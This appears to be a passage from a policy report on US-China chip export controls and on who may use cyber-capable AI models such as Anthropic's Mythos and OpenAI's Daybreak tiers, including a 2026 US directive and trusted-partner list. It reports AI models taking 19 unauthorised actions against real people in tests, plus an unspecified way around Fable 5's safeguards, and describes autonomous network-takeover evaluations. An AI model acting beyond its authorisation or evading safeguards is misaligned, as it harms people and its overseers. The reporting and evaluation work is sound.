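China's replies through October 2025 look like a spiral, since they covered more and more goods and, after the first, came within days of the US measures. The sixth reply doesn't fit this pattern. China has so far answered the new US rule only with words, even though the rule threatens a third of its expected supply of advanced computing power, arguably more than the blacklist extension did.

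Both governments had felt the damage in between, which probably explains the change. In Fearon's terms, China's 2025 mineral controls made private information about its strength public, and the United States backed down. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain after that, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. Beijing saw the November rule as breaking the American side of the bargain, while American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

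China's restraint has other possible causes. Xi may have wanted to avoid spoiling a summit he was about to host. In a syndicated report published by NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that Chinese officials blame the rule on divisions within the American government and regard Trump as their best hope of stopping more controls. BIS's unusual announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule supports her account of a divided government. China may also be waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule.

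Much of the US escalation responded to circumvention of earlier controls rather than to Chinese retaliation such as mineral bans, so it does not fit a spiral between governments. The 2023 rule targeted Nvidia's redesigned chips, the blacklist extension targeted the use of subsidiaries, and the 2026 rule targeted renting and smuggling. The United States would probably have kept closing these gaps even if China had never retaliated. A truce between governments may therefore not end the escalation, because it would not stop companies from looking for new gaps.

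China's responses from 2022 to 2026 have not gone beyond trade. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in Bloomberg's report on the November rule that export controls upset China more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. But an attack on Taiwan would endanger the factories that make the chips, and the controls probably work too slowly to cause the sudden shift in power that would motivate a preventive attack.

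Mutual dependence may also be temporary. China is trying to replace American chips, and Trump has promoted deals with Australia, India and Japan to reduce reliance on any single supplier of minerals. If the United States secures other suppliers first, China loses its best means of retaliating while the chip controls still harm it. China would have less reason to retaliate if it replaced American chips first, but it would also have less to lose by retaliating.

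Events in January and February will provide better evidence. The trade truce ends on 10 January and the mineral suspension on 27 January. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, will also take office in January. From mid-February, data centres must have licences for their Chinese customers. A bill before the current Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat it as "a pretty big red line".

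## A company chooses who may use a model that can hack: Project Glasswing

American officials restrict chips partly because they fear what a rival could do with a model that can break into computers. By April 2026 the American company Anthropic had built such a model and had to decide who could use it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts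 rattled* quotes a leaked Anthropic draft that warned of a coming wave of models that would far outpace defenders.

Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block dangerous uses before it sold the model widely. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), it conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built good enough safeguards.

Anthropic also stood to gain from the restriction. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell to the public is good publicity, and partners would pay to use it once their free credits ran out. But tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) make it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing.

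AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, still more than the 16 that the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged across all its attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed.

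Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. This is a serious capability, but the tests do not show that the model's owner could disable a rival state.

### How the circle widened

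Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support or secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

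On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It sought partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people with few licences. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied this criterion evenly.

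A week later Anthropic found a way to sell the model to everyone else. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. The two are identical apart from the limits on what users can do with them, as *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains. Fable 5's safeguards block dual-use cyber work, meaning work that could serve attack as well as defence. (A US government order soon interrupted access to both models.)

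Outside the restricted fields, mainly cybersecurity and biology, a Fable user loses very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in a later pair of models, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. An export control on a chip, by contrast, denies the buyer that chip for every purpose, including medical research.

From August, some business customers could have the restricted model, Mythos 5, scan their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers would receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not give the model other instructions. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a user try to steer the model towards something harmful.

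### From a list of partners to an application form

OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, but justified it differently. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by objective criteria, checking identities automatically where possible. In August it reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

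Anthropic moved towards the same approach in October. It opened three tiers to applicants, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the requirements for each. The Glasswing partners moved into the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Identity check and basic account security |
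| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks that test a system's defences | Proof of expertise, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Mock attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review together with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Most defensive work, on general models with fewer blocks | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
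| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced research and testing, on models trained for cybersecurity | Further approval, and a separate one for the newest model |

OpenAI checks an individual's government ID and looks at signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor use and allow work only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Anthropic also bans extortion, election interference and physical damage in every tier, and requires separate approval before a security firm uses the model for its clients.

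The tiers differ greatly in practice. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests of the kind that professional testers make. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent for Red users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into frequent refusals. Blue access helps with routine defensive work, which the test did not cover, but it changes almost nothing for advanced work.

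A published test is better than a company's own list of partners because rejected applicants can find out what to improve. Anthropic lets them try again after seven days. The companies still control access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. At OpenAI, support staff can neither overturn nor explain a failed identity check. OpenAI acknowledges on its help pages that it has withdrawn some individuals' access because of an error in its own verification process.

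Access also affects which security companies do well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while competitors outside the programme lacked it, however good their staff were.

### Differential access

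The idea of giving defenders a head start is older than Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025) calls it differential access and describes three approaches, each stricter than the one before.

Under "promote access", a developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can and helps defenders use it. Under "manage access", it offers a riskier capability with conditions, such as an identity check or a usage limit. Under "deny by default", it refuses everyone except the defenders it has admitted. Glasswing began as deny by default. Fable 5 and the October tiers are closer to managed access, and free scanning for open-source projects promotes access.

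Before choosing an approach, a developer assesses how much the model would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. It also considers whether technical controls can remove the dangerous part, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. The first approach might suit a model that can only explain a known flaw, while a model that can take over a network by itself might need the third, at least until controls improve.

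The developer then has to choose its defenders, and Ee and colleagues sort them by how critical they are and how mature their security is. Their three groups are keystone defenders, critical organisations with little security capacity, and less critical defenders whose work makes others more effective. A large operating-system maker would belong to the first group, a small water company to the second, and an independent researcher to the third. One scheme they sketch, a rapid response force of keystone defenders, resembles Glasswing's first membership.

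Defenders still get priority under a deny-by-default policy, because attackers will probably get a similar capability eventually. If a developer withheld its model from everyone, no attacker could misuse that model, but hospitals and software makers couldn't use the head start to prepare before someone else released an equivalent.

This reasoning works well for criminals, whom nearly everyone agrees to exclude. It works less well for rival states, because each regards its own agencies as defenders and the other's as attackers. A developer can check that an applicant is a bank, but it cannot check that a government will use what it learns only to protect itself.

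### How long the head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lead by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. The best open model, a Chinese model from June 2026 called GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

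The consequences depend mostly on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a partner needs two months to find and fix a flaw, and attackers get an equally capable open-weight model four to seven months after the partner does. The figures below are illustrative.

| User | Repair installed | If attackers catch up after 4 months | If attackers catch up after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or cloud user whose software updates itself within days | Month 2 | 2 months to spare | 5 months to spare |
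| Organisation that takes 3 months to install the repair | Month 5 | Exposed for 1 month | 2 months to spare |
| Organisation that takes 6 months to install it | Month 8 | Exposed for 4 months | Exposed for 1 month |

The lead protects anyone who installs the repair within two to five months of its release. Even five months is too short for slow organisations. Hospitals and factories are often slow for good reason, since an update can stop a machine that has to keep running.

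Organizations that get access later also have less time to fix flaws before attackers catch up. The June group joined about two months after the launch. If attackers caught up four months after the launch, those partners could finish a repair, but their customers would have almost no time to install it. If attackers took seven months, customers would have about three months to install it. A security team that first got a Mythos-class model in October, six months after the launch, would have at most a month left, which is less than it needs to fix one flaw.

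Mythos Preview's real lead over open models may be longer than this. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match the big jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models, although it beat GLM-5.2. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models in six to twelve months. That is roughly eight to fourteen months after the launch, which would be just about long enough for the slow organisation.

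But progress has been speeding up. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The April models exceeded even that faster trend.

Two months may also be too little time for repairs. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic reported that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a similar backlog in a project covering 41 open-source codebases. OpenAI's models and outside experts had identified 858 issues and written 263 repairs, of which the maintainers had accepted 143. That leaves five in six issues without an accepted repair, though some may turn out to be harmless and work on others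 is presumably continuing.

Skilled attackers can also learn that the flaw exists from the published repair, and a longer lead would not solve this problem for the slow organisation. In the example, they could learn of the flaw in month 2, six months before the slow organisation is safe, whether or not they have a strong model.

### Who was left out

The first complaints were about access for US allies. By mid-May, AISI had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, while the European Union was still waiting for access. On 2 June the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

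Starting with the UK can be defended, because AISI had been testing the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and early tests are more useful when experienced testers run them. But Anthropic had not published what the EU needed to do to qualify. Even China could buy H200 chips under published terms. The EU was admitted after about two months, so it had little reason to do more than complain.

Poorer countries have a stronger complaint. The named launch partners were all American, and the June expansion reached more than 15 of the world's almost 200 countries. India was one of them, according to Business Today (2026), so the programme did not leave out poorer countries altogether. Part of the problem is that Anthropic chose partners whose failure could affect many people, an estimated 100 million for most of them. A power company that served every household in Ghana would fall far short of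 that number. The figure was not a strict threshold, but choosing partners this way still favours large suppliers, most of which are in rich countries.

The October tiers have no size requirement, and an independent researcher in Accra can apply for Defense Access. However, the FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and is tightening its restrictions on organisations and jurisdictions it considers high-risk. A defender in such a place, however well trained, may be refused because of where they live.

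The companies all ask applicants to show good security before they get the tool, which puts weak organisations at a disadvantage. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires controlled devices, background checks and evidence of a working security programme. These requirements make sense, because a thief could reach the model most easily through a careless customer. But a small water company with one part-time technician is unlikely to qualify for anything beyond the lowest tier.

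Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security and up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, according to StateScoop. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to recipients including local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Credits pay for finding flaws, but they do much less to shorten the six months that the slow organisation in the example takes to install a repair, because installing it requires staff and permission to switch machines off.

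### Repairs for outsiders, and the risk of attack

The best reply to all these complaints is that excluded countries also get the repairs. When Anthropic reported the flaws it had found in OpenBSD and Linux, the maintainers fixed them for every user, including users in China and Iran. Similarly, when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a Russian ministry can remove it from its own computers by installing the update. The excluded side got no comparable benefit in the earlier cases; Azerbaijan's drones, for example, did not make Armenia safer.

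This benefit covers only shared software. Google has no reason to examine the program that runs another country's tax office, and possibly nobody outside that country has the code. An excluded state therefore still has to defend its own systems with weaker tools.

It also depends on partners reporting what they find. A partner that kept a flaw secret could use it to break into other people's systems, and outsiders could not know. Anthropic's rules forbid unauthorised attacks, and its monitoring could catch some of them. But the company said in its April announcement that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

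A foreign government would take more notice of those words than of the usage policy. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* also relays a report that Anthropic has placed about six engineers inside the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones. The placement makes it harder to dispel the suspicion Patell and Guest describe, that American AI companies act for their government, though it does not by itself show that the agency uses Anthropic's models to attack anyone.

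Releasing the model to everyone would remove the favouritism but create a worse problem, because criminals would get it on the same day as hospitals and would need to find only one unrepaired flaw. AISI points out that a developer that publishes its model's weights also loses the ability to monitor or ban users. Hospitals in excluded states would be among the targets, even if those states welcomed the equal access. The stronger criticism of Glasswing is that Anthropic could have published its selection criteria and admitted more defenders sooner without an open release.

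### No documented effect on how states behave

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their programmes in detail, and AISI has measured what the models can do. These accounts contain no direct evidence that any state hacked more, hacked less or started a new programme because a company refused it a model.

Such an effect would be hard to detect. Anthropic's announcement named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of earlier state-backed attacks, so further attacks by any of them would prove little. An increase could also have other causes, since the United States was tightening its chip controls in the same year and attackers were getting better AI tools. Reported break-ins might even rise because Glasswing was working, as partners with a stronger model should notice more of them.

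The closest thing to a reaction is the Chinese fear of American hacking tools that DigiChina's contributor described. If this fear influenced Beijing, its visible effect was to help bring China to the AI talks. But China had other reasons to talk, and it was developing its own models long before Glasswing.

Under the bargaining model, a short lead might not provoke anything worse. A state that expects to have an equivalent AI model within a year has little reason to fight over this one, since its weakness will soon pass. It would have more reason to fight if it believed the gap would widen, and Anthropic's call for a decisive American lead gives it grounds to think so.

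## The US government chooses who may use frontier models: the June 2026 order and the trusted-partner list

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members by itself. Two months later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave US officials a say in who gets early access to the most capable models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

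### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The director bases the decision on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The benchmarking process is classified, but officials may share a model's results with developers and researchers.

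Developers can choose whether to take part. One that does goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

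The 30-day period was a compromise. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that this period comes before release to trusted partners, though press reports often described it as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. A developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to those partners permanently.

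Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. This stops officials from treating the order itself as a licensing power, but they can still use any other law, and ten days later they used export controls.

The order could help some of the small defenders whom Glasswing served least. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but sets aside no money for this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting infrastructure and keeping the United States the global leader in AI among the order's aims.

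A rival state would probably pay most attention to the NSA's role, because the government can have a covered model for a month before any partner does. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how officials use the model but doesn't specify them. The NSA may be one of the first users, and its job includes both defence and preparing attacks, so a rival could not tell which one the model was being used for, as in the opening example.

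### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m., three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which export officials tell one company it needs a licence without writing a rule for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the letter's authority to a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and to an export regulation aimed at foreign military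 intelligence.

Unlike the department's long-standing advice on rented chips, the letter treated giving a foreigner access to a model over a network as requiring an export licence.

A ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not quickly tell who was foreign. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses scheduling software that sends requests to Fable 5. When an Indian nurse on a temporary visa opens the software, that can legally count as an export to India, but Anthropic sees only a request from the software company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns of similar problems with companies' internal tools and with autonomous agents, which can pass a foreigner's request to a model without any login. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, too many to check in one evening.

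Unlike the chip rules, which sort countries by risk, the directive treated a British bank, an Indian software firm, an Emirati ministry and the Chinese army alike. Anthropic already refused to serve companies in China, so most of the people who lost lawful access were Americans or citizens of countries on reasonable terms with the United States.

Some organisations kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that the directive did not explicitly mention this model and that at least some of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners could still use it. Dragos, an industrial-security firm, confirmed that it could. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not. Techzine reported that ENISA had only been invited to use the model, contrary to the earlier report that it had received it, and that it learned after the directive that it could no longer have access.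 The public had lost the version with strong safeguards, while a few organisations kept one that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. A few hundred known users are easier to supervise than the public, but that would also have justified giving ENISA access.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later referred to "diversion risks", the export-law term for the risk that something will reach a forbidden user or be used for a forbidden purpose. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

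Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed its grounds. It called the finding minor, said that the government had presented its evidence only verbally, and argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It added that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied that standard to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

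Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, and officials may have known more than they shared. Anthropic's point about other models is harder to dismiss, because the directive left those models on sale. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, the directive denied America's rivals very little.

### Eighteen days later, and a staged release for OpenAI

On 26 June the department sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department found "significant progress" and allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. According to DW, these were a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

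Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks as the reason, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government, according to DW. The letter of 26 June also mentions a commitment to work with officials on future releases. The reversal therefore doesn't show whether officials had overreacted or Anthropic had fixed a real problem.

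OpenAI also limited access to a model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Semafor describes the group as government-approved users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release, which followed the next day.

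| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: vetted organisations |
| 12 June | Export directive | No customers |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations | Mythos 5: a small group of American firms |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | A small group whose names the government has |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public, worldwide |
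| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | The public |

The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. In the earlier illustration, a partner needed two months to find and fix one flaw, so 13 days would have given defenders only a small head start. The delay was more useful to officials, who could test the model and decide whether to allow its release.

OpenAI's case shows more clearly than Anthropic's how much power the government had gained, because nobody ordered OpenAI to do anything. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already concluded that the "voluntary" programme amounted to compulsory advance approval. The timing supports both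 papers, although OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with a large customer or had its own doubts about the model.

The Center for American Progress calls all this a stark contradiction of section 3(c). Legally, it probably wasn't, because the department relied on export powers instead of the order. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" request would care more about what had happened to Anthropic than about which statute officials cited.

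### A partner list without published criteria

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, takes this to mean that the two companies needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House insisted participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026) describes the same report more cautiously, as a move towards having a central body, called Gold Eagle, approve partners.

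*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for information about software flaws that AI models find. The order assigns it to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, but gives it no part in choosing who may use the models. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had added that power. Combining the two jobs makes some sense, because a body that knows which software nobody has checked also knows who could make good use of a model.

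Officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and went through it with companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Accounts of who attended the meeting differ. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. A source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies attended.

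Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the government's 30 days with a model, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every user, and even the developer's employees have only limited access. Several officials share the review, and no single agency is in charge.

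The framework excludes open-weight models. Nolan notes that this could help smaller developers catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles, but those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The framework therefore omits the Chinese models that most worry US officials, who have little choice because an American review cannot restrict access to a model that a Chinese company has already put online.

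By September companies badly wanted to be on the list but did not know how to join it. *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, in The Information, calls membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In June the law firm A&O Shearman, which Just Security quotes, noted that the order contained no criteria for choosing partners and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. A company without lobbyists in Washington would find that advice hard to follow. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the August preview.

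### Developments since October

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

New commitments have dealt with other matters. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, and that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days from early October, or until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

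On 3 December the group's officials met the signatories and set dates. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim to have an independent board committee carry out a first review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps may make the models safer, but they include no procedure for a hospital or a foreign ministry to become a trusted partner.

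Anthropic has published more about access than the government has. Applicants can see from its October tiers that officials take part in decisions about the highest tier, but not what those officials look for.

### Allies lose their place in the queue

The G7 met partner countries and AI executives, including Altman, at Evian in France on 17 June, five days after the directive. Early access for allied governments would have been an obvious request at the meeting, but the first relaxation of the directive, nine days later, went to American firms.

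Britain had the most to lose, because AISI was used to testing American models before release and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official explained the request by saying that these are American companies and that officials want to secure American systems before partners get the models.

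This is a defensible reason for a short delay. Any government with access to a new model could use it to find flaws in American networks, and even a close ally's copy could leak. But the request also had a drawback for the United States, because it asked companies to keep new models away from AISI, whose tests can reveal dangerous behaviour. Nolan reports that in July AISI caught Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests run with internet access and with key safeguards off.

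The companies responded differently to the request. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, perhaps because American officials had already finished with it.

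Britain responded mildly, with a government spokesperson saying that no country could tackle the risks alone. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. According to the Telegraph, the administration dropped its request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report, interprets this as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work, though neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed the reversal.

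Britain's restraint is weak evidence that it thought the request fair, because it relies on American companies for models to test and had little to gain from a public quarrel, and the dispute lasted only weeks. If resentment has a lasting effect, it is more likely to affect decisions about whose models to depend on.

There are some signs of this in Europe. An industry guide by Digital Applied (2026) refers to a "sovereignty backlash" after the directive, and in August Nolan's newsletter linked to an article on whether the French developer Mistral could protect Europe's independence in AI. These are comments by a business site and a journalist. Even if a government announced a national model tomorrow, it might have planned it long before June. Mistral and the UAE's first Falcon model both date from 2023, and India chose a company to build a national model in 2025. In all three cases, the directive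 could only have strengthened an existing reason to build at home.

A country that doesn't want to wait for a national model can download a Chinese one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. Before June, most foreign companies would probably have chosen a stronger American model over an open-weight one a few months behind. Now they also have to consider that the US government can cut off their access to an American model in an evening, while nobody can take back an open-weight model they have downloaded to their own servers.

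This alternative depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights and on the Chinese government allowing it. If China restricted exports of its best models, it would keep foreigners from using their hacking skills but lose the customers it is gaining from American restrictions. Countries that build no frontier models would lose the most, since they would then need permission from one of two governments to use them.

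The directive changed little for China, because Anthropic already didn't serve Chinese companies. The order changed more, because officials now help choose partners. This gives foreign governments evidence of the close links between American AI companies and the US government that Patell and Guest worried about. They can reasonably treat a refusal by Anthropic as a refusal by Washington, and assume that the NSA had the model first.

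### Four tests of legitimacy

People subject to a restriction can judge its legitimacy partly by whether it comes with published criteria, reasons, an appeal and a time limit, even though they usually cannot see how officials reached the decision.

| Test | The June directive | The trusted-partner list |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; it was a letter to one company | None; the order does not define a trusted partner |
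| Reasons given | National security, without details | The order requires none |
| Appeal | Little ordinary court review | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Time limit | None announced; it lasted 18 days | 30 days for the government's access, none for the partners' |

The trusted-partner list's criteria are less transparent than those of the other schemes in this report. The Non-Proliferation Treaty stated its cut-off date publicly, though India objected bitterly to it. The AI Diffusion Rule named the countries in each tier, so European officials could complain about their placement. A bank that fails to become a trusted partner cannot tell which criterion it did not meet.

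Without stated reasons for the government's choices, charges of favouritism are hard to answer. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models when it sent the June letter. The Center for American Progress thinks the action may have been legitimate, but argues that this history leaves little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. It also describes a hypothetical case in which a president admits one political party to the list and not the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because the list is secret.

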